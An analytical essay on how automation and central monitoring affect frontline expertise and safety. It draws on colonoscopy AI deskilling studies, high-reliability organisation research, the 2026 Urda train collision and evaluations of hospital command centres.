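In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of how automation erodes skill, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued from existing studies and examples that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder.

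Frontline expertise is lost partly because the physical skills of manual control deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how large an adjustment to make and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with only a few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the automation fails.

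If the output starts swinging after an operator takes over, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or they are causing the swings themselves. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge also decays, becoming harder to retrieve when people seldom use it. Bainbridge argued that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom lessons can't replace this practice, because trainees struggle to understand or remember facts they have never used.

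Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have. If so, the early years of automation are a poor guide to the later ones. Suppose a plant automates and then loses 5% of its remaining original operators each year. About 60% are still there after ten years, 36% after twenty and 21% after thirty. The managers could see two decades of good results and wrongly conclude that manual training had never been necessary.

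Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. A company that bought the system to save money may be reluctant to pay for that training.

The argument is persuasive and fits well with Andersson's finding that manual skills faded among Swedish turbine operators, but it doesn't establish how fast skills fade or which ones a plant still needs. It applies to controllers as much as to field crews, so a company that cuts field jobs and automates the control room can weaken both groups at once.

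### A fall in detection among experienced doctors

The most widely discussed recent evidence on loss of skill concerns a bedside AI aid for colonoscopy, not a central display. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI marks possible growths on the screen the doctor is already watching.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. For a separate trial, the clinics used the AI only on some days, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards.

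Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the clinics were also much busier in the second period. They did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left room for patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with so much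 experience could lose a skill in three months, and they may only have changed their habits.

Some of the study's other results are also reasons for caution:

- With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is still below the 28.4% they had managed before it arrived. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight points. Either the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI's help, or the patients or working conditions had changed.
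- The clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- The number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

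### Later studies find no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
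|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients where necessary. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error included a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

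*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. But doctors tend to improve with experience, which could hide some loss of skill.

These results may not contradict the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested people after taking it away, so a change in habits could have disappeared by then. They also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian measure would not have shown a decline if doctors were mostly missing small growths. Missing mostly small growths would also fit the stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

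A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. AI may quickly change how hard doctors look, but a lasting loss of skill remains unproven. The six-point fall is not a sound estimate for control rooms, because the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided, while a field crew might go years without closing a particular valve by hand. Skills could therefore fade much further at a plant, but the colonoscopy studies can't show whether they do.

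### When the display fails

A site's loss of expertise matters in an emergency only if that expertise would have helped. It would probably help with an everyday fault, like the thin spot that baffled the computer-trained crew at the paper mill, because veterans have seen such faults many times.

The displacement argument is weaker for rare disasters, because most veterans have never handled one. But a company that loses its veterans may still lose people who would notice early that something had changed.

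The missing expertise may also exist elsewhere. A specialist who supports ten sites could see more unusual faults in a year than a worker at one site sees in a decade. That experience helps during a failure only if staff can reach the specialist and the specialist can still get reliable information, which may be difficult if the display is what has failed.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't possible. A simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainees also need to practise general problem-solving.

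The 1996 flight simulation gives this some experimental support, since a period of manual control helped people notice more failures. But the experiment measured how well they monitored the automation shortly afterwards, not whether they kept a manual skill for years.

Doctors have proposed the same remedy for AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They argue that practising a task less isn't always harmful when a machine does it reliably, since people can give more attention to other things. It becomes unsafe if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it would need when the AI is missing or wrong.

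Time without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors in the Polish study already had regular AI-off days, and if the fall in detection was real, those days did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Practice might work better if the doctor searched unaided first and then repeated the search with the AI on, although this would take longer and be less comfortable for the patient.

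### Getting people back to the site

Rotation gives controllers time in the field and field workers time at the screen. It should help controllers understand what callers are describing and field workers understand what the display leaves out. It also costs money, because a control room that needs 20 controllers would need about 22 if each of them spent one shift in ten at the site.

The evidence for rotation is mostly indirect, but the Longford case suggests that visiting a plant is a weak substitute for working there. Esso's engineers visited frequently after the move, yet the plant still lost much of the surveillance they had provided. After the explosion, Esso reviewed how often engineers should visit, whether to put them on a formal roster and how much time they should spend with operators. The coroner complained that the company's response did not make clear how much engineering support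 would be at the plant.

Regular rounds keep people near the equipment, but they can become a routine of collecting numbers. Operators at Longford recorded readings from local instruments four times a day, but this didn't reveal the danger. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A round is likely to be more useful if workers have to compare today's readings with last week's and report anything unusual, and if they hear what came of their reports.

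None of these measures restores a field crew's authority. A worker may know the equipment well and practise every week but still need permission to stop a pump. Companies should therefore track the four losses separately. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure detection with and without AI as separate indicators. Similarly, a pipeline company could time how long a crew takes to close the main inlet valve by hand once a year, and check whether the crew is still allowed to do it without calling the control room.

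## Who decides in high-reliability organisations

High-reliability organisations run dangerous technology but have far fewer serious accidents than their risks would suggest. In some of them, the right to make a decision, such as stopping a pump, shifts as the situation changes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Researchers who studied these organisations called this deference to expertise.

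The person who knows most may be a sailor on deck at one moment and a controller at a screen the next, so this isn't simply an argument for letting the frontline decide.

### Carriers, air traffic and a power company

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying three organisations that seemed to fail very rarely: the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. As a rough test, Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

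On an aircraft carrier, planes land on a short, moving deck while the crew fuel and arm others nearby. Many of the deck crew are about 20 years old and turnover is high, so long service can't explain the safety record. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) attributes it more to constant training and to having several people check the same thing.

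Carriers also had a central display. An officer below the tower kept track of the aircraft by moving cut-outs around a tabletop model of the deck. The model showed where each aircraft was, but not a fuel leak or a loose tool that an engine might suck in. To cover this gap, the Navy gave even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck the authority and duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong.

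In one well-known case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony. The response was expensive, but it showed everyone on board that it was safe to admit a mistake.

La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, described three ways these organisations worked. In routine periods, orders came down through the ranks. When the pace rose, as when many aircraft had to land, the people most skilled at the task took charge and senior officers might follow their lead. In an emergency, everyone switched to roles they had rehearsed. Similarly, when traffic built up in air traffic control, colleagues gathered round the busiest controller's radar screen to watch for trouble, and supervisors helped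 instead of giving orders.

### Having the bubble

Navy crews said that someone who held the whole situation in their head "had the bubble". That person combined sensor readings, people's reports and what the ship's own equipment was doing into one picture. Having the bubble is close to situation awareness, but sailors used the phrase while they worked, whereas researchers usually measure situation awareness by stopping the work.

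Crews also talked about "losing the bubble", meaning that they no longer understood what they were looking at, which could happen even when their information was good. Having an ordinary phrase for this probably makes it easier for a controller to admit the problem and ask a colleague to take over, rather than keep quiet.

An operator's mental picture of the situation, known in the Navy as "the bubble", can also be wrong. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had one of the Navy's most advanced combat displays, and its computers recorded the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Rochlin later described the case as a failure to keep the bubble. The Berkeley researchers had been impressed by the Navy's carrier crews, but a crew in the same Navy could still misread a correct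 display.

### The five principles

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, turned this research into advice for managers in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which is unrelated to the 2025 study of plant operators with the same title. They listed five principles:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong.
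- **Reluctance to simplify:** they resist the first convenient explanation and look for evidence against it.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they pay close attention to what is happening now in the work itself.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they prepare to contain and recover from errors they did not prevent.
- **Deference to expertise:** they let decisions move to the people who know most about the problem.

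Sensitivity to operations means that managers keep in touch with the work as people do it, which may differ from the plan. A central display can help by showing the current state of many places at once. But a manager who watches only the display will miss whatever it leaves out, such as the complaints about the level transmitter at Texas City. The principle therefore depends on people reporting small oddities and someone in the centre connecting them. At Longford, operators recorded readings and put up with nuisance alarms for days, but nobody connected these signs after the engineers had left.

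In a 1999 paper with David Obstfeld, Weick and Sutcliffe called deference to expertise "underspecification of structures", meaning that the organisation deliberately leaves some freedom over who decides what. In their account, people have to know who understands which problem, the person in charge has to be willing to give up a decision, and the expert has to recognise when a problem is outside their competence and pass it on. The later name is easier to remember, but it can give the impression that the organisation should only obey its experts.

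The Enbridge spill shows how deference to expertise can go wrong. Staff nominally followed the principle by deferring to the leak-detection analyst, but his expertise was in the software, and the problem now concerned the pipe. The operator who said "I'm leaking" had better evidence about that. Deference to expertise depends on how well the organisation judges who the expert is, and people may have to make that judgement within minutes, under pressure, before they have identified the problem.

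### When the controllers are the experts

The people who know most about an electricity grid are often already in its control room. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman studied the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, during and after the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, and published their findings in *High Reliability Management* (2008).

The controllers had to keep generation and demand balanced from moment to moment. Field workers cannot do this because they cannot see the balance of the whole grid from a power station. Roe and Schulman found that the way controllers worked depended on how unpredictable conditions were and how many options they had.

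| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions are steady** | "Just-in-case": large reserves cover most surprises | "Just-this-way": controllers impose emergency measures, such as cutting off some customers |
| **Conditions are volatile** | "Just-in-time": controllers put together a solution as they need it | "Just-for-now": controllers use quick fixes that may cause the next problem |

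"Just-for-now" is the most dangerous mode because each fix uses up options. A controller might call on the last spare generator at 3 p.m. and have nothing left when a line fails at 4 p.m. Declaring an emergency and cutting off customers moves the grid into "just-this-way", which is unpleasant for those customers but makes the grid calmer to manage.

Roe and Schulman called the skilled controllers, dispatchers and support staff "reliability professionals". These professionals could recognise patterns across the whole grid and also work out what might happen in a particular case. They worked between designers and regulators, who tended to think in general rules, and people at a single site, who tended to think in particular events.

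Such controllers' expertise can be displaced much as a field crew's can. If a company or regulator introduces a new market or new software without consulting them, the change may remove the options they rely on. Influence would then shift from the control room to the system's designers, and moving authority to field crews would not reverse this.

The study covers one organisation in depth during an exceptional period, so it doesn't establish that controllers elsewhere have the same skill. In 2003, FirstEnergy's grid controllers went more than an hour without noticing that their grid was failing.

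### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could make every dangerous technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified technologies by complexity and coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators neither expect nor easily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack to absorb it.

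Tightly coupled systems leave no time for debate, so someone at the centre has to give orders that everyone else carries out at once. Complex systems need a different way of deciding, because nobody at the centre can foresee every combination of faults. The people nearest the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise.

A system that is complex or tightly coupled, but not both, is manageable. Perrow thought a dam could be run from the centre because it is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university could leave decisions to its departments because it is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs staff to obey instantly and also to question what they are told. Perrow argued that no organisation can demand both of the same people. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, though they might be rare.

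The Berkeley researchers replied that organisations can switch between deciding by rank and deciding by skill. The aircraft carriers they studied relied on rank in quiet periods and on skill in busy ones. Bigley and Roberts (2001) found something similar in a large fire department, which built up and took down its command structure as a fire changed. The formal commander stayed in charge, while particular decisions moved to whoever was best placed to make them.

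Another reply, which Weick offered in 1987, is that an organisation can centralise people's assumptions through training and shared stories, then trust them to decide on their own. Two well-trained sailors at opposite ends of a deck will tend to make compatible decisions without asking anyone. This seems right for situations that training covers, but Perrow was mainly worried about those it doesn't.

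Another difficulty with the carrier evidence is that the carriers may have combined central and local control successfully because they had more slack than Perrow's hardest cases. If the deck isn't ready, a pilot about to land can usually go round again or fly to another base, but the operators of an overheating reactor can't delay their response in this way.

### Good decisions that add up badly

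In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues Dulac, Marais and Carroll argued that both sides had missed that safety is a property of the whole system, so people can each make a sensible local decision and still cause an accident together.

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in March 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had worked on the ferry's design, the loading ramp, the timetable and the crew's duties, each solving their own part of the problem, and few of them could see how the parts would combine. The bridge also had no light to show the captain whether the doors were shut.

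Leveson and colleagues also distinguished reliability from safety. A pump that starts whenever someone presses the button is reliable, but it is unsafe if starting it sends hot oil into a brittle heat exchanger, as happened at Longford.

The objection is strong against giving local staff control over everything, but weaker against giving them the right to stop an operation. A sailor who halts landings makes the ship wait, while one who orders a landing on his own judgement could kill people he can't see. An organisation can therefore give staff the power to stop more freely than the power to start. But stopping isn't always safe, as a railway collision in Spain shows.

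### Few cases, chosen for their success

The case for deference to expertise rests largely on organisations that researchers chose for their success, which makes it hard to know which of their habits mattered. If 70% of all organisations deferred to expertise and doing so had no effect on accidents, a researcher who visited three successful ones would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding that all three did so.

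The researchers needed to compare the organisations they studied with similar ones that had failed, but mostly could not. The political scientist Scott Sagan came closest in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined how the US military had handled nuclear weapons. The military's record looked excellent from outside because no weapon had gone off by accident, but Sagan found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence and raised the alarm. The intruder was probably a bear, but at an airfield in Wisconsin a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots to their nuclear-armed aircraft. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the Berkeley one.

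Success may not last either. In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and the company took 95 minutes to stop the gas. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its power line had started. These events don't refute the Berkeley studies, which took place decades earlier and looked at a different part of the company. But they make it risky to assume that a highly reliable organisation will stay that way, or to copy its habits because of its record, as hospitals have since tried to do.

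The research is best read as careful description. It shows that people in some dangerous workplaces do shift decisions from one person to another, and that a workplace can do this and have a good safety record, but not how many accidents the practice prevents.

### Urda: an order to proceed at normal speed

A train collision in Spain on October 28, 2026 is a hard case for all these ideas, because it happened even though one driver had questioned an order and the driver of the train ahead had reported that she was stationary.

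A Renfe high-speed train, AVE 2080, ran into the back of a stationary train belonging to a rival company, Iryo, near Urda station on the line from Madrid to Seville. *One month since the Urda tragedy* (Bustos, 2026) reports that the Iryo train carried 152 people and the AVE 386. By November 28, 69 people had died and about 20 were still in hospital.

The trouble began when LZB failed. This system continuously monitors the position and speed of trains and sends drivers their instructions. Without it, trains on that stretch ran under the older trackside signals, and orders passed between drivers and Adif's control centre at Atocha station in Madrid. Adif is the state company that runs the tracks.

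The times below come from the first note by AITAT, Spain's accident investigation authority, and from recordings and a preliminary reconstruction. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarises the note, *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes the recordings, and *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes the reconstruction.

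| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails, and the AVE's driver reports the fault |
| 08:36 | A controller tells him to reset LZB and resume at normal speed. He asks, "At normal speed?" The controller says yes |
| 08:41 | The Iryo driver reports that her train is stationary at Urda's entry signal |
| 08:43 | First clear sign that the AVE is moving |
| About 08:48 | The Iryo driver reports that she still can't depart |
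| 08:51 | The AVE is travelling at about 236 km/h |
| 08:53 | The AVE hits the Iryo train at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

If this reconstruction is right, the centre learned that the Iryo train was stationary about two minutes before the AVE set off. Even at 08:48 there was time to act. At around 214 km/h, the AVE would have been roughly 18 kilometres away. It would have needed two to three kilometres to stop, based on the distances for 200 and 250 km/h in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026).

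The order also left out a speed restriction. A railway line is divided into blocks, each normally limited to one train at a time. Signals guard the entrance to a block, so a train already inside may get no further warning of another one ahead. Bustos writes that everything indicates both trains had stopped in the same block, in which case the rules required restricted speed. The transport minister said that drivers without LZB must keep to 40 km/h so they can see obstacles in time, according to The Brussels Times' *'Driver, proceed at normal speed'* (2026).

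Following that rule would have taken about half an hour longer. The AVE had stopped around 25 kilometres behind the Iryo train, a distance that takes 37 minutes at 40 km/h and seven or eight minutes at 200 km/h.

Qué!'s *Iryo contradice a Puente por el accidente de Urda* (2026) reports that Adif says it told the Iryo driver to continue at 08:41, while Iryo denies that she received an order to restart. Telecinco's *La caja negra del Iryo revela que la maquinista intentó contactar* (2026) reports that the train's recorder shows she tried several times to reach the centre before the crash.

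### The driver who refused

Another Iryo driver received a similar order and rejected it. He told the centre that he should run on sight, meaning slowly enough to stop short of anything he could see. He said he knew this fault meant a train was occupying the block ahead. The centre apologised, according to internal reports cited in elDiario.es' *El centro de control "pidió disculpas" al maquinista del Iryo* (2026).

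This driver may have refused the order after the collision, so the contrast with the driver who obeyed does not show that a firmer refusal would have saved 69 lives. Crónica Central's *El centro de control ferroviario se disculpó con el maquinista de Iryo* (2026), which summarises other outlets' coverage, places the order after the accident. It also lists an El Mundo headline saying that this driver's train almost hit the wrecked ones. Sáiz-Pardo says only that the refusal came "amid the chaos", and the exact time remains unsettled.

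If the refusal came later, it could not have alerted the centre in time to save the AVE, though it may have prevented a second crash. Controllers would also still have been ordering normal speed after the first crash.

Neither driver could see the danger from his cab. The one who refused knew what the fault meant, much as British drivers who win arguments with control rooms often win them by knowing the rules. The AVE's driver may also have known what the fault meant. *El maquinista del AVE alertó al centro de control de Atocha* (Pastor, 2026) reports that he had told the centre the system was detecting a train ahead. If that is accurate, he gave the centre the decisive fact, questioned the order, and then accepted a one-word answer.

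### What the controllers could see

Nobody has yet made public what was on the controllers' screens. Onda Cero's *En qué condiciones trabajan los operarios del centro de Atocha* (2026) reports that unions, drivers and railway experts said within two days that this had to be known before anyone drew conclusions. AITAT's investigators examined the controller's workstation and collected the signalling logs from Urda, so the answer may well exist. A judge also ordered the centre's records to be preserved, according to Arias's *Quién dio las órdenes, con qué información y bajo qué protocolo* (2026).

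If the screen wrongly showed a clear track and the controller relied on it, that would look like over-trust, or perhaps a reasonable mistake. But Guerra and Martín (2026) report in *Los controladores alertaron hace cinco meses de la fatiga* that investigators are also looking at whether the equipment intermittently showed the track as occupied when it was clear, which controllers describe as a recurring problem. A controller who had seen many false signs of an occupied track might dismiss a true one. This would be distrust, as at Enbridge, and teaching controllers to be more sceptical of their screens would make it worse.

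The recordings suggest a third possibility that has little to do with the screen. The Iryo driver had said she'd lost transmission "with the target speed of 40" and was stationary. The controller then told his colleagues that the train had a 40-kilometre restriction, "so it's moving forward", according to The Brussels Times. He may have remembered the number but forgotten that the train had stopped. On the London Underground, overhearing helped staff keep one another informed, but here anyone listening in the room would have heard the wrong information.

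### Overload, authority or something else

The controllers themselves mostly blame workload. They had warned about fatigue five months earlier and said they lacked staff. RTVE's *Los controladores de Atocha denuncian saturación en la red del AVE* (2026) reports that Atocha's controllers said at the end of November that the network was saturated and that more trains had arrived since the market opened to competition, without more people to manage them. In *El testimoni d'un controlador d'Adif* (Rexach, 2026), a controller at Adif's centre in Zaragoza says it is impossible to keep up during an incident.

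The controllers have an obvious interest in this explanation, but the recordings are consistent with it. The failure affected six trains along 63 kilometres of track, and one operator told the AVE's driver that the staff were "getting a bit confused". According to Igea, however, at least five people at Atocha should have been monitoring the line and the two trains, so a shortage of staff can't fully explain what happened. A train may be monitored less well by five people who each assume somebody else is watching it than by one person who knows it is their job.

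AITAT's predecessor had warned in 2025 of "systemic" shortcomings in communications with trains, according to RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2025 de "carencias sistémicas"* (2026).

Authority seems to have mattered as well. The mistake was to let a controller's word replace the rule about running on sight. That rule is a neat answer to Perrow's dilemma, because when the central system fails, the driver becomes responsible for avoiding a collision and runs slowly enough to do it. The order to proceed at normal speed took that job away from the driver while nobody at the centre was doing it. The centre did not have too much authority in general, since only it was in contact with both drivers and someone there had to connect what they said.

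Leveson and colleagues' objection also applies here. Telling the Iryo driver to keep trying to restart was reasonable if nothing was coming up behind her, and sending the AVE on would have been much less dangerous if the Iryo train had left, but the two decisions together were deadly.

On the evidence so far, overload and a misunderstood phone call explain more than over-trust in a display does. That could change once the signalling logs are public. AITAT says all hypotheses remain open and expects to publish its final report within a year. A separate judicial investigation is still secret, and the controller who gave the order has declined to testify. El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reports that the line was still closed on December 2, and that AITAT had sent air and sea accident specialists to Urda because its railway branch was not fully staffed.

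In its first recommendation, on November 8, AITAT called for trains on high-speed lines to run at restricted speed, as a temporary measure, whenever an incident forces them onto backup safety systems. This would spare a tired controller from deciding which trains need the precaution, and a driver from arguing for it.

### The power to challenge or stop

It is easy to give frontline staff the right to challenge an order, but they may not use it. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, somebody in the cockpit had failed to notice or challenge an error. The Board looked only at accidents, so the figure doesn't show how often crew members prevented one by speaking up.

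Airlines responded to such findings with crew resource management, which trains junior pilots to question captains and captains to listen. Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed the studies of this training in aviation and other fields. Trainees generally liked it, but its effects on what they learned and did were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had improved safety.

In a more rigorous test, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, then put them in simulated operations where a colleague was about to do something questionable. Those who had taken the workshop did not challenge their colleagues more than the control group did. Participants said they held back because they were unsure of the problem, respected the other person's experience or worried about the response. A train driver who asks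 "At normal speed?" and hears "Yes" probably has the same doubts and less time to resolve them.

A formal right to stop has a similar weakness. Enbridge's controllers had the authority to shut the pipeline down and a rule for when to do it, but they restarted it twice. "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", the title of a study of stopping work by Weber and colleagues (2018), comes from a worker's remark.

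Besides being trained, the workers in the more promising cases only had to show that the normal conditions for going ahead were missing, which is much easier to argue over a radio than that there is a danger. On the carriers, a sailor could stop operations without asking and expect no punishment. The British drivers had a rule book, a strong union and a signaller to call. The Spanish driver who refused was asking to do what the rules already required.

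Railway procedures could give drivers the right to run on sight when LZB fails, whatever the controller says, and require a controller who wants normal speed to first confirm aloud where the train ahead is. Having to confirm this at 08:36 might have exposed the problem, because staff were struggling to work out which trains had reconnected.

A driver with the power to stop also needs protection from following trains. The Iryo train was stationary, which is usually safest, but its passengers were in danger because nothing stopped the train behind. A driver who stops on a busy line has to be sure that the control centre knows and will hold other trains. A railway could test this in a simulator by having a controller give a plausible but wrong order during a signalling failure. It could record how many drivers challenge the order, how many controllers change their minds, and how long the warning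 takes to reach the next train.

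## Whether central monitoring makes work safer

Accident reports are a poor guide to whether central monitoring makes work safer overall, because they cover failures, such as a leak that a control room missed, but not the leaks it caught in time. A fair test also has to count the periods when nothing went wrong. Hospitals are the best place to find this evidence, because they record every death and each patient's length of stay, and some have taken part in randomised trials.

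### The case for watching from the centre

People in a central room can see patterns that nobody at a single site can. A nurse in the emergency department knows that a patient needs a bed, but may not know that one will be free in an hour three floors up. According to McInerney and colleagues, Bradford's command centre was meant to anticipate such bottlenecks.

A centre can also let hospitals share scarce specialists. Intensive care patients do better when an intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, runs the unit. But 85–90% of US hospitals did not staff their units this way, according to *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*. Keeping one doctor on duty around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, so twenty small hospitals would need 80 intensivists. A remote centre with three on duty at a time would need 12.

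Finally, somebody at a centre can keep watch when local staff are busy. A nurse treating a bleeding patient can't also notice that the patient in the next room is breathing faster. Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, used software in 19 hospitals to predict which patients were about to deteriorate. Nurses in a remote centre reviewed the alerts and phoned a nurse at the hospital, who went to the bedside. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* (Grosman-Rimon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programme was associated with three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). Kaiser did not randomise the hospitals, but it introduced the system in stages, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting.

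The Kaiser programme is probably the best example of central monitoring working well in hospitals, and it still relied on on-site staff to examine patients.

### Bradford and its neighbour

Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023) studied Bradford's command centre in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the weekly figures and tests whether they shift when something changes. The study compared about 204,000 emergency admissions at Bradford between January 2018 and August 2021 with about 291,000 at Calderdale and Huddersfield, nearby hospitals without a command centre.

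Bradford began a programme to improve patient flow in July 2018, installed the first displays in May 2019 and activated the centre that December. The pandemic interrupted hospital-wide staff training, which resumed in May 2021. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in each rate since the first half of 2018.

| Stage at Bradford | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, comparison hospitals | Readmissions within 72 hours, Bradford | Readmissions within 72 hours, comparison hospitals |
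|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-flow programme | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| First displays | −1.5 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +2.6 |
| Centre activated | −1.3 | −1.3 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Training resumed | −2.5 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.2 |

Mortality fell at Bradford, but it fell at least as much at the hospitals without a command centre. Subtracting the comparison hospitals' change from Bradford's removes whatever affected both. For the first stage, this gives −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6 points in the comparison hospitals' favour (confidence interval −0.6 to 1.9). None of the four differences in mortality was statistically significant.

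The size of the falls in the death rate is also hard to take literally. Bradford's average death rate at the start was 1.5% of emergency admissions, so it couldn't have dropped by 2.5 percentage points. The model measures each change against a projected trend, and only six months of data from before the first stage were available for the projection.

Bradford appears to have done better on readmissions than the comparison hospitals, but the timing gives little reason to credit the displays. Its rate fell from 8.2% to 6.8% after the patient-flow programme began, ten months before the first display arrived, and then barely changed. Much of the later gap opened because readmissions nearly doubled at the comparison hospitals, possibly for reasons unrelated to Bradford. Infections after surgery, which the researchers could measure only at Bradford, did not change significantly.

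Mebrahtu and colleagues found no significant effect on any outcome when they modelled only the arrival of the displays and the activation of the centre. A worthwhile benefit is still possible, because the estimated change in mortality after the displays arrived was −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.3. The pandemic also reached Britain about three months after the centre opened, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects. But related work by the same team found no improvement in patient flow either, and the centre was supposed to make patients safer by improving flow.

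### Hospitals that report on themselves

Reports from single hospitals are much more favourable. In their review, Grosman-Rimon and colleagues describe these results:

- **Johns Hopkins, Baltimore:** emergency patients waited 6.3 hours for a bed in the medicine department, down from 9.7, and occupancy rose from 85% to 92%.
- **Jefferson Hospital:** the number of times a month that the hospital had to turn ambulances away fell from 86 to 7.
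- **Carilion Clinic:** patient transfers rose by 19%, and the average stay shortened by 0.3 days.
- **Humber River Hospital, Toronto:** 2.2 in every 100 patients came to harm in hospital, compared with 5.7 elsewhere in the province.

Most of these are measures of efficiency, and only the Humber River result concerns what happened to patients. Greater efficiency can also make care less safe. When a hospital's occupancy rises from 85% to 92%, its spare beds fall from 15 in every hundred to eight, so a night of heavy admissions fills it sooner.

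Before-and-after figures like these are weak evidence. Hospitals are most likely to build a command centre when they are struggling, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one anyway. They often hire staff and change their procedures at the same time. A fall from 86 diversions to 7 is too large to be luck, but a new rule about when to turn ambulances away could have contributed as much as the command centre. Hospitals are also more likely to publish results they are pleased with. Bradford would have been counted as a success without the comparison with Huddersfield.

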